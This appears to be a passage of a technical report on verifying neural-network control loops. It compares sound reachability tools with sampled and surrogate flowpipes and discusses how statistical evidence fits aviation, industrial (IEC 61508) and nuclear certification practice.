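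The size of the set also depends on what the method claims about it. For twelve independent copies of the toy loop, the exact reachable set after one step is a box of ±0.6 in each coordinate, while a box of ±0.587 contains 99% of the joint states. The second box has 23% less volume, although neither is larger than its claim requires. A statistical method can therefore look tighter than a sound one simply because its guarantee is weaker.

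The total time should include simulation, training, calibration and set computation. Tuning time is usually not counted. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's settings, including how finely it splits the starting set, differ between benchmarks. A surrogate's training time likewise leaves out the time spent on any network designs that the analyst tried and dropped.

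Runtimes also reflect code quality. JuliaReach's time on one benchmark fell from 232 to 66 seconds after its developers rewrote some of its libraries.

### Sound tools in 2026

The table gives the competition's largest benchmarks and some smaller ones that caused trouble. A dash means that the tool's developers reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
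|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 12 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | inconclusive | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violation, 7 s | violation, 6 s | violation, 2 s | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | verified, 5 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 7 s | verdict unclear, 0.9 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | inconclusive | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
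| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | inconclusive | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | – | inconclusive | – |

(For attitude control, immrax's results table records a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.)

The quadcopter is the only benchmark with twelve state variables that any tool proved safe. The airplane results are quick because one unsafe run is enough to show a violation, so they are weak evidence of how well the tools compute large reachable sets. CROWN-Reach proved the quadcopter safe by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces and analysing them in parallel, but it took about 100 times as long as CORA.

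Still, this is progress. In 2023, only one of the seven tools that Wang and colleagues tried could handle a similar quadrotor task.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Spacecraft docking has only four, with linear plant equations, yet no tool has verified it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety requirement, which limits speed according to distance. The requirement can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grows out of control over the 40-second horizon. JuliaReach could verify a version with half the range of starting velocities.

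The cart benchmark also has four state variables, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the computed sets looser.

On two versions of a cart-and-spring benchmark, immrax was the fastest tool, verifying each in about 0.04 seconds. JuliaReach took just over 0.1 seconds, and CORA took 2 to 5 seconds. However, immrax's developers report results for only six benchmark instances, all with continuous feedback.

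None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so the competition doesn't test sound tools on large networks, where sampling should have its clearest advantage.

### What the surrogate studies spent

The next table breaks down the resources used in the three surrogate studies by Hashemi and colleagues. For the 2025 study, the training and set-computation times are the average time per network or set multiplied by the number of networks or sets.

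| Year and system | State variables, time steps | Target ε | Calibration runs | Simulating them | Training | Calibration | Set computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, cruise control | 6, 50 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 122 s | 2 h | 3 s | 10 s |
| 2023, quadcopter | 12, 50 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 273 s | 2 h 25 min | 4 s | 7 s |
| 2023, Laub–Loomis | 7, 200 | 0.01 | 160,000 | 19 min | 2 h 30 min | 92 s | 93 s |
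| 2024, quadcopter | 12, 100 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | not given | 2 h 4 min | 1 s | 160 s |
| 2025, quadcopter | 12, 100 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | not given | 1 h 6 min | 2 s | 143 s |
| 2025, quadcopter, long horizon | 12, about 4,500 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | not given | 4 h 13 min | 117 s | 135 s |
| 2025, powertrain | 27, 4,000 | 0.05 | 10,000 | not given | 4 h 31 min | 142 s | 256 s |

Training takes most of the time in every row. In the 2023 quadcopter study, the set computation took less than 0.1% of the total time, which was about two and a half hours. That total is too low because it includes simulation time for the calibration runs but not for the runs used for training.

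The 2025 training times are harder to interpret because Hashemi and colleagues trained the networks on 18 processors at once and reported an average time per network. Training for the first 2025 quadcopter experiment took 66 minutes if that average is the elapsed time divided by the number of networks, or about four minutes if it is the time each network spent on its own processor.

Set computation took 7 seconds in the 2023 study and 160 seconds in the 2024 study. The later study covers twice as many time steps at a hundredth of the miss rate and uses a larger network that predicts the whole run, so the longer time doesn't mean that the method got worse. By the 2024 study's count, the earlier method would have needed 24 million calibration runs to support the same claim, which would take nearly four days to simulate at the 2023 speed per time step.

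The powertrain is the largest system in the table, with 27 state variables. Hashemi and colleagues took the model from a 2012 paper by Matthias Althoff and Bruce Krogh on reachability analysis for systems that switch between modes, and added Gaussian noise. Sound tools could handle the 27 state variables alone, but the model is so sensitive to the noise that they can't produce a useful flowpipe. Hashemi and colleagues don't describe the powertrain's controller as a neural network, so the result is evidence only about plant size and horizon.

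Among the 2026 surrogate studies, Nath and colleagues analyze the largest system, the swimming robot with 28 state variables. They treat its simulator as a black box, whereas a sound tool would need the equations. The diffusion-model study by Huang and colleagues went up to 8,192 variables, but it used too few calibration runs to support its stated guarantee.

### The Laub–Loomis comparison

Hashemi and colleagues compared their 2023 surrogate method with CORA on Laub–Loomis, a standard benchmark with seven state variables and no neural controller. They left out the noise so that CORA could analyse the system. Each state variable starts in an interval 0.3 wide, and the horizon is two seconds. CORA used the system's equations, while the surrogate method used only simulated runs.

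They plotted the two flowpipes together but gave neither their volumes nor CORA's running time, so the comparison can't show a gain in speed. The surrogate method took nearly three hours in all, and its result covers 99% of runs from one distribution of starting states, whereas CORA's covers every starting state. The plot does show that a flowpipe learned from data can be compared with one computed from equations.

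Giving both methods the same information would be hard because CORA needs a model. The analyst would have to fit one to the simulated runs and account for the model's error, which would make CORA part of another surrogate method.

If each run produced one score instead of 1,400, calibration would need 459 runs for 99% coverage at 99% confidence. At the reported speed, simulating them would take about three seconds instead of 19 minutes, though training would still take two and a half hours.

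### Neural benchmarks in both literatures

Cruise control allows a closer comparison on a neural loop, although the results come from separate papers. The 2023 study and the 2026 competition use the same equations of motion, starting set and five-second horizon. The slowest sound tool verified the safe distance in 3.2 seconds, while the surrogate method took just over two hours, about 2,300 times as long. Different computers are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

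The two tasks still differ because only the surrogate study includes noise. Their controllers may also differ, since Hashemi and colleagues do not describe the network they used.

The quadcopter results are similar. CORA took 33 seconds and the surrogate studies took hours, even though CORA's starting box had 64 times the volume. CORA's version again has no noise. On these two benchmarks, an analyst who has the equations and can leave out the noise gets a stronger claim in much less time from a sound tool.

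A fairer test would also require the sound tool to handle noise. Each 2023 quadcopter run contains 600 noise values, and with probability at least 99% all of them stay within 4.3 standard deviations. A sound tool could treat that range as a set of allowed disturbances. If it then proved the loop safe, the loop would be safe with probability at least 99% from every starting state, a stronger guarantee than the surrogate method claims. But Liu, Jafarpour and Chen criticise this compromise, and the resulting sets might be too loose to prove safety.

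### What grows with dimension

The 2024 study by Hashemi and colleagues applied one method at one coverage level, 99.99%, to a small system and a larger one.

| | Van der Pol oscillator | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 12 |
| Numbers in each run | 100 | 1,200 |
| Calibration runs | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Training runs | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Training time | 25 min | 124 min |
| Set computation | 1.6 s | 160 s |

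The smaller system had more calibration runs, which was a free choice because, with one score per run, the rank rule requires 9,999 for both. Training and set computation do depend on how many numbers each run contains. (Part of the difference in set computation comes from the oscillator's tiny starting set, which did not need splitting.)

Dimension affects the work per run even in calibration. A powertrain run contains 108,000 numbers, 90 times as many as a 100-step quadcopter run. Calibrating on 10,000 powertrain runs took 142 seconds, while calibrating on 20,000 quadcopter runs took two seconds.

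A surrogate that predicts the whole run at once also grows with the number of outputs. For the powertrain, a last hidden layer of 400 neurons would need 43 million weights to connect to the output layer. The 400 small networks in the 2025 study have about 1.2 million weights in total, and interpolation fills in the remaining time steps.

The Koopman surrogate of Nath and colleagues avoids much of the difficulty of a long horizon. At step 200, a bound on the state has passed through only two nonlinear functions, compared with 400 in an ordinary loop.

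Training data get sparser as more coordinates vary at the start. If 14 of the powertrain's coordinates vary, halving each one's range divides the starting set into 16,384 pieces, so the 10,000 training runs leave many of them empty. The surrogate may predict badly in those pieces, which would make the calibrated set larger.

Small errors in width also matter more in higher dimensions. If a set is 10% too wide in every coordinate, its volume at one time step is 3.1 times too large for the quadcopter and 13 times too large for the powertrain. When the bound is on distance instead of probability, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with dimension.

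### When the surrogate is worth training

An analyst checking a single requirement can often skip the surrogate. For spacecraft docking, which no sound tool has verified, 459 runs without a violation would support a claim of 99% safety at 99% confidence. Those runs contain about 18,000 control steps and would take a few seconds at the speed of the 2023 quadcopter simulation. JuliaReach's developers say that simulations indicate the controller is correct, so it would probably pass the test. A direct test of the 50-step quadcopter at 99.99% coverage and 95% confidence would take about three and a half minutes.

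The hours of training produce a flowpipe that the analyst can check against later requirements without new runs, but only while the loop stays the same. If a team retrains the quadcopter's controller 100 times, CORA can check all 100 versions in just under an hour. Repeating the 2024 surrogate procedure for all of them would take nearly nine days, not counting simulation time.

Nath and colleagues reduce this work by calibrating one error bound for a family of reference paths. Each new path then needs only a new set computation, provided it comes from the same planner as the paths used in calibration.

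## Presenting statistical evidence to aviation certifiers

A certifier who receives the quadcopter's flowpipe has to decide which rule a 99.99% coverage figure helps satisfy. Aviation authorities use probabilities mainly for equipment that can break. They accept software on evidence that its developers specified, wrote and checked it carefully enough. A coverage claim is a probability about how a software-controlled loop behaves, so it fits neither scheme well.

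### Failure rates for systems, rigour for software

Under American and European rules for large aeroplanes, manufacturers grade each failure condition by its worst effect. A catastrophic condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard, may have an average probability of at most 10^-9 per flight hour. The limit is 10^-7 for hazardous conditions and 10^-5 for major ones. Regulators derived the catastrophic limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total of 10^-7 per flight hour equally among them.

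For hardware, engineers can calculate a system's failure probability from the measured failure rates of its parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10^-10.

Software doesn't wear out, and every copy contains the same design errors. Developers therefore follow DO-178C, a standard that assigns software a level from A to E according to how severe its failure would be. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The objectives include tracing code to requirements, independent review and testing every decision in the code. Meeting these objectives does not produce a failure rate, and the safety assessment must not treat a software level as one.

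Some of these objectives mean little for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage, because every neuron takes part in every calculation.

A coverage figure can't be compared directly with the system target, because it is a probability per run and the target is per flight hour. If each five-second quadcopter run leaves the flowpipe with probability 10^-4, the union bound on leaving it at least once in an hour, or 720 runs, is 7.2%. To guarantee 10^-9 per hour this way, the probability for each run would have to be at most 1.4 × 10^-12. The two figures also cover different events. Leaving a flowpipe isn't necessarily catastrophic, and the 10^-9 target includes sensor and motor failures, which the simulated runs usually leave out.

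### What DO-333 requires of a formal method

Applicants can replace some DO-178C reviews and tests with mathematical analysis if they follow the DO-333 supplement. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the effort to write this guidance, which was meant to make formal methods a recognised approach. Applicants must express the software or its design in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the formal property matches the original requirement. The method must also be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true", a definition quoted in *Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis-tool maker AbsInt.

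A coverage claim does not meet this definition under either of two readings. If the property is that the toy loop's state stays within the sampled set, it is false, but runs leave the set so rarely that a test of 459 runs would pass it at least 63% of the time. If the property is instead that at most 1% of runs leave the set, a test at 99% confidence will still pass some sets for which it is false. Lowering β to 10^-16, as Lin and Bansal did, makes such a mistake less likely than many faults in the computer running the test, but the definition still does not allow for it.

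When a method combines a sound proof with statistical calibration, the proof is easier to defend to certifiers than the calibration. If a tool proves that a loop is safe for all perception errors up to 0.1, the proof could qualify as certification evidence, with the error bound as an assumption. The applicant still has to justify that assumption, and a calibration showing that it holds in 99% of runs means that it may fail in the other 1%.

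Even when a theorem and its algorithm are sound, rounding errors can make the tool that implements them unsound. Applicants may also have to qualify the tool before relying on its output. NASA expected applicants to need more guidance than the DO-333 supplement gives, so in 2012 it commissioned the study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins that led to *DO-333 Case Studies*.

DO-178C doesn't treat ordinary testing as proof. AbsInt quotes the standard's statement that testing "in general, cannot show the absence of errors". Developers derive tests from the requirements to expose mistakes, so passing them doesn't support an estimate of how likely the software is to fail.

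### Butler and Finelli's argument

The best-known case against measuring software reliability for life-critical systems is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The paper considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units in parallel.

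Butler and Finelli then consider whether a reliability growth model could shorten the wait. Such models predict a program's failure rate from the rates measured as its developers find and remove bugs. They fitted one to six experimental programs. At ten inputs per second, the target allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. For one program, the model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. For the other five, the predicted time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

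Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one execution in a million, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the voted system fails with probability of about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, the figure could be as high as 10^-2. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the level required. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

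Butler and Finelli concede one exception. A system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could be tested to this level in 16 days. They set it aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs per second and someone has to decide whether each output is right.

Fast simulation makes this exception much wider. The 2023 quadcopter simulator ran about 730 times faster than real time. Showing a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour with 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion simulated hours without a failure, which would take 26 days on 10,000 computers each running at that speed. With a reachability requirement, a program can also judge the output by checking whether each run entered the unsafe region.

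This answers the part of the argument about computing time, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents real flight. If a fault that the simulator never produces causes one crash in every 100 million real flight hours, the true rate is at least ten times the target. Ruling out such a fault by flying takes about as many real hours as Butler and Finelli calculated, so their argument still applies to the simulator, even where it no longer applies to the software.

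Other writers accept the limit and examine what can be claimed below it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in all cases. He infers that standards will probably not require quantification, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

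Bev Littlewood and John Rushby answered the objection about independence in 2012, for systems with two channels. One channel is complex and has a measured failure probability. The other is simple enough that it may contain no error at all. If the simple channel is perfect, both can never fail together, so the probability of joint failure is at most

P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

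Multiplying values of 10^-4 and 10^-3 gives a bound of 10^-7. Testing can support the first value, but the second is a judgement about a proof and the people who made it. Multiplying them requires care if the same evidence informs both.

Butler and Finelli's reasoning doesn't specifically support development standards. They say that experiments can't show which design method produces ultra-reliable software, so the choice must rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". No experiment has shown that meeting the 71 objectives of level A gives a failure rate of 10^-9. The better argument for the standard is its long service record, but that record covers conventional software.

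### Europe's rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing guidance first and then approving applications under it. The guidance centers on learning assurance, which means evidence about the data and training process as well as the finished program. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that "the training performed on sampled data sets can generalize" to operational data.

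A generalisation bound is such a guarantee: it limits how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". They expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theory, including measures of a model's complexity, "to show the model will not fail under new inputs". A generalisation bound cannot show this because, like a coverage claim, it limits only the average error over a distribution, so the model may still fail on some inputs from that distribution.

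A holdout test on fresh data seems to me the most practical route to LM-04, because complexity bounds need far more runs. For the Christoffel sets described earlier, such a bound needed 190,000 runs in two dimensions, while testing the finished set needed 459.

EASA also managed MLEAP, a research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The project looked for means of compliance on data representativeness, generalisation and robustness. For robustness, an EASA project presentation (2023) lists "Empirical, statistical and formal methods" as the available approaches. That wording allows for statistical evidence but doesn't specify how much credit it would receive.

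EASA's current guidance, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024 as the second issue of its AI concept paper. Several of its objectives concern the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. Objective EXP-05 is to monitor whether inputs stay within that domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The distribution matters for coverage claims. A monitor can check immediately whether a starting state is in range, but it needs many flights to detect a change in distribution. If the quadcopter starts in the corners of its permitted box on 1% of flights, instead of the 0.0064% assumed in calibration, every start is still in range, and the first corner start takes about 100 flights on average to appear. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes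 processes and formalisms for specifying operational design domains.

Two further objectives apply to surrogates, which EASA describes as "another step away from reality". Applicants have to record the reference model's accuracy, and identify and reduce any uncertainty that the surrogate adds. A surrogate's accuracy should match the credibility of the reference model or "be compensated for". Inflating a flowpipe by a calibrated error bound is one way to compensate. This bound covers only the difference between the surrogate and the simulator, so applicants need separate evidence for how closely the simulator matches the aircraft.

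Applicants should also be careful with the word "calibration", because EASA uses it differently from the conformal prediction literature. EASA calls a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In conformal prediction, calibration means setting a threshold on held-out runs, which can be done even if the model's own probabilities are badly wrong.

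At first, EASA will accept machine learning only in less critical roles. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its condition that the machine-learning parts "do not include IDAL A or B" items, the two highest assurance levels. EASA also limited early applications to networks trained offline on labelled examples, so its guidance did not cover the many neural controllers that learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning.

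A proposed third issue of the concept paper extends its scope to reinforcement learning and automation that may operate without a human present. EASA (2026) opened it for comment until 12 August. Binding rules are following more slowly. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with what it calls "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. This work is based on the second issue of the concept paper, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes the proposal as the first of two parts.

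In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave Asia-Pacific authorities a list of questions to put to applicants. One is whether validation covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Random sampling covers the normal conditions well but the edge cases hardly at all, so an applicant would also need directed tests. According to the same document, tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. This could help users of statistical methods, because a holdout test checks a flowpipe however it was made. The surrogate and the set-computation software might therefore not need qualification, but the simulator and the program that counts escapes still would.

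### The joint standard and the American approach

Industry committees in America and Europe are writing a joint process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so applicants can't yet cite it as a finished standard.

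A trained controller with fixed weights produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the probability in a coverage claim comes from the starting states and disturbances. Butler and Finelli make this point about all software, which they describe as deterministic programs receiving random inputs. EUROCAE's page on the committee attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for a controller of this kind.

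The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing its approach to AI from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven principles from its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. The FAA wants to use existing processes where they work, begin with low-risk functions, and rely on industry standards. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will approve only the fixed kind at first. A calibrated flowpipe also requires a fixed network, because retraining the network invalidates the flowpipe. None of the seven principles sets a required coverage or confidence level.

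An early FAA project involved a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, so a wrong one has little effect, and the function is assigned level D, the lowest level with any DO-178C objectives. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions that existing rules don't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as a deliberately easy first case.

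### ACAS X and acceptance by simulation

ACAS X is a much larger example of simulated probabilities supporting acceptance in aviation. It is the successor to TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers assigned penalties to near collisions, alerts and changes of advice, then used dynamic programming to compute the best advice for each state in advance. The aircraft carries the results in lookup tables.

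The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it).

In a near collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. International standards for collision avoidance limit the ratio of near-collision risk with the system to the risk without it. The limit is 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system, 0.32 when it has one but doesn't respond, and 0.04 when both aircraft respond. The developers also counted unnecessary alerts and reversals, because pilots lose trust in a system that often disturbs normal flights.

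The probabilities come from encounter models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted the models to radar recordings of American air traffic, so that a computer could generate any number of new encounters with realistic speeds, turns and climbs. Suppose 1% of a million simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system, and 0.15% do with it. The risk ratio is then 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.004, which is precise enough to compare with a limit of 0.18.

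This avoids the problem that Butler and Finelli raised because each simulation begins with an encounter already under way. Radar data show how often encounters occur, so their frequency doesn't have to be simulated. The system is also a last resort behind air traffic control and the pilots' lookout, so it can be worth having even if it fails to prevent 18% of near collisions. A flight control system with that record would be unacceptable.

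The ratio still depends on the encounter model and on the simulated pilots. Standard simulations assume that a pilot starts to follow the first advice after five seconds. An adversary, or a new type of aircraft that climbs differently from the recorded traffic, would change the ratio even if the tables stayed the same.

Formal analysis helped find weaknesses that may not show up in an average. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove in which positions each type of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how both aircraft move. They compared the result with a development version of the tables and found states where the advice conflicted with the theorem. Lee's adaptive stress testing, described earlier, searched a prototype for likely near misses. RTCA, which also published DO-178C, published the standard for the airliner version in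 2018.

The neural versions of ACAS X in verification research differ from the published standards, which use tables. Acceptance of ACAS X is therefore no precedent for accepting a neural controller. The table for an early version for unmanned aircraft took up over two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce its advice in under three megabytes. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, a tool that proves properties of ReLU networks. They proved, for example, that the score for "no alert" never exceeds a stated limit when the other aircraft is distant and slower. Such a proof concerns one output at one moment, and most don't establish whether the two aircraft then miss each other.

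### Uses open to sampled reachable sets

Collins relied on documentation and test results for its approval, and the ACAS X developers relied on simulated risk ratios for acceptance. Neither case rested on a conformal or sampled reachable set. A case based on such a set may exist elsewhere, since applicants and authorities settle many details in unpublished documents. The European and American texts described above leave open several uses of these sets.

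| Use | What sampling can supply | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation of a low-criticality network | a holdout bound on its error rate | that the test data match operation |
| Surrogate in a design analysis | a calibrated bound on its error | the accuracy of the simulator |
| Warning threshold for a monitor | a limit on the false-alarm rate | how many real problems it misses |
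| Effectiveness of a safety net | a coverage figure or risk ratio | the encounter model and pilot response |
| Search for design faults | examples of runs that fail | that no other faults exist |

Sampling can also support a design in which a neural controller flies the aircraft and a simple backup takes over whenever the state leaves the flowpipe. The backup would be conventional software, developed to the level that the worst failure requires. The coverage claim limits how often the aircraft needs the backup. With a miss rate of 10^-4 per five-second run, the backup may be needed in up to 7.2% of flight hours, and the design meets the 10^-9 target only if the backup fails at most once in about 70 million takeovers. Reducing the miss rate to 10^-6 relaxes this to about once in 700,000. Both figures assume that the backup can recover from any state just outside the flowpipe. A sound method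 is better suited than sampling to checking this assumption, because it must hold for the worst state in a set.

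## Presenting statistical evidence for road vehicles, industrial plant and nuclear protection

Engineers who protect chemical plants and nuclear reactors have used failure-free tests as evidence for decades. Their reliability targets are much easier to test than those in aviation. A reactor's shutdown system rarely has to act, and other safeguards back it up, so its designers typically claim a failure probability between 10^-2 and 10^-4 per demand. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and the statistics treat it like one run of a neural control loop.

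### Counting failure-free demands under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that use electronics and software. It grades safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a tank overheats, into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure probabilities. Annex D of Part 7 (IEC, 2000) gives the failure-free history that software needs for each level.

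| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours if the function is continuous, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 | 460 | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 4.6 billion |

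The counts are rounded values from the zero-violation rule. Annex D attaches five conditions. The test demands must have the same distribution as real demands, the tests must be independent with respect to the cause of failure, and the testers need an adequate way to detect failures. There must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail.

Annex D's counts are ten times higher than the bands require. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the upper limit of each band, so SIL 3 at 99% confidence requires 4,600 demands. Annex D's 46,000 would show that the software meets the band's stricter lower limit.

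The last column matters for neural controllers because most act continuously. If each five-second quadcopter run counted as one demand, a failure probability of 10^-4 would lie on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Over an hour, the bound on the same loop's failure probability is 7.2%, as given in the section on aviation, which is 7,200 times the limit for SIL 1. Coverage per run therefore suits functions triggered by an outside event, such as emergency braking.

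Annex D also lets engineers add up operating experience from several sites if the software version is identical, the inputs are similarly distributed and the sites report failures reliably. Ladkin and Littlewood object that "similar" is too weak. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. The supplier's records contain no such input, but a new user's plant occasionally produces it, and the software then stops performing its function. They conclude that the two input distributions must be identical.

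That is stricter than the mathematics requires, because the earlier total-variation bound also applies here. If an input that switches on maintenance mode occurs once in 1,000 demands, it adds at most 10^-3 to the probability of failure on demand, which would use the whole allowance for SIL 3 but only a hundredth of the allowance for SIL 1. The engineer still needs evidence of how often such inputs occur, which the supplier's records cannot provide.

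Annex D includes a separate test of how accurately software handles thresholds in its inputs. With k input variables and uniformly distributed tests, an accuracy of δ requires (1/δ)^k tests, so two variables at 1% accuracy require 10,000 tests. At the same accuracy, the six coordinates that vary in the quadcopter's initial state would require 10^12.

Practising safety engineers have little confidence in the annex, although the evidence for this is informal. A 2022 mailing-list message, quoted in a reply by Jones (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, 2022), reports almost universal agreement that the annex is not enough, and much disagreement about what to add. Jones answers that the larger problem is the lack of experiments on how software fails. Ladkin and Littlewood have heard from assessors that many developers simply want to "put in the numbers". They know of very few cases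 in which anyone adequately demonstrated the reliability the software needed.

A third edition of the standard is close to completion. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised Annex D, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. According to Alexeev (2025), a functional safety consultant, the new edition makes some provision for machine learning, but how much statistical testing is enough remains unresolved.

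### Sizewell B and later reactors

Sizewell B, a British reactor that began operating in 1995, was an early test of what a regulator would accept for protection software. *Sizewell B* (Hansard, 1989), from the record of the UK Parliament, describes a computer-based primary system designed to protect against all faults and a secondary system that used no computers. The nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate without an acceptable safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. According to the same record, the inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to finished product.

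*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that British guidance of the time also never allowed analysts to assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. Later accounts of the licensing give 10^-4 as the original target for Sizewell B's primary system and 10^-3 as the figure finally accepted. Demonstrating these figures at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 and 4,600 failure-free tests, respectively.

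*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests on a representative set of the equipment, using a purpose-built test harness. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) presents other engineers' analysis of the program code, which they did without running it. The tests were one part of a safety case that also relied on code analysis, design review and the separate secondary system.

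British regulators have kept this division. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records a proposal for the UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C, to run 5,000 statistical tests on the protection equipment and potentially 50,000 on a simulator. If none failed, the 99% confidence bounds would be 9.2 × 10^-4 and 9.2 × 10^-5, just inside the two targets from Sizewell B. At the older Dungeness B station, engineers used statistical testing to support a claim of only 10^-2 for parts of a replacement control system.

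Kuball (2024), in slides for the operator EDF Energy, describes how such tests work. Engineers build a probability model of the demands the device will meet, draw independent tests from it, and check automatically whether each response is correct. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) developed a similar approach for the US nuclear regulator in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*.

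### What failure-free operation can show

Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a record without failures can raise confidence in software. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing.

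Prior knowledge changes the formula to ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a, where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. If a = 1, the time the software has an even chance of surviving is b before the test and b + t₀ after it. An engineer who wants this time to be a million hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore assume 999,000 hours before testing, and the test contributes a thousandth of the final figure.

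A good development record cannot fill this gap either. If a company's last 20 products all met their target, and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one will miss its target is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one military command system, raising the estimated mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 time units meant extending the total test time from 6,380 to 74,364.

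Littlewood and Strigini considered combining different kinds of evidence, but expected only a modest improvement. They preferred to design the rest of the plant so that nobody has to rely on an extreme reliability figure for software. The British limit of 10^-4 and the backup controller described for aircraft both follow this principle.

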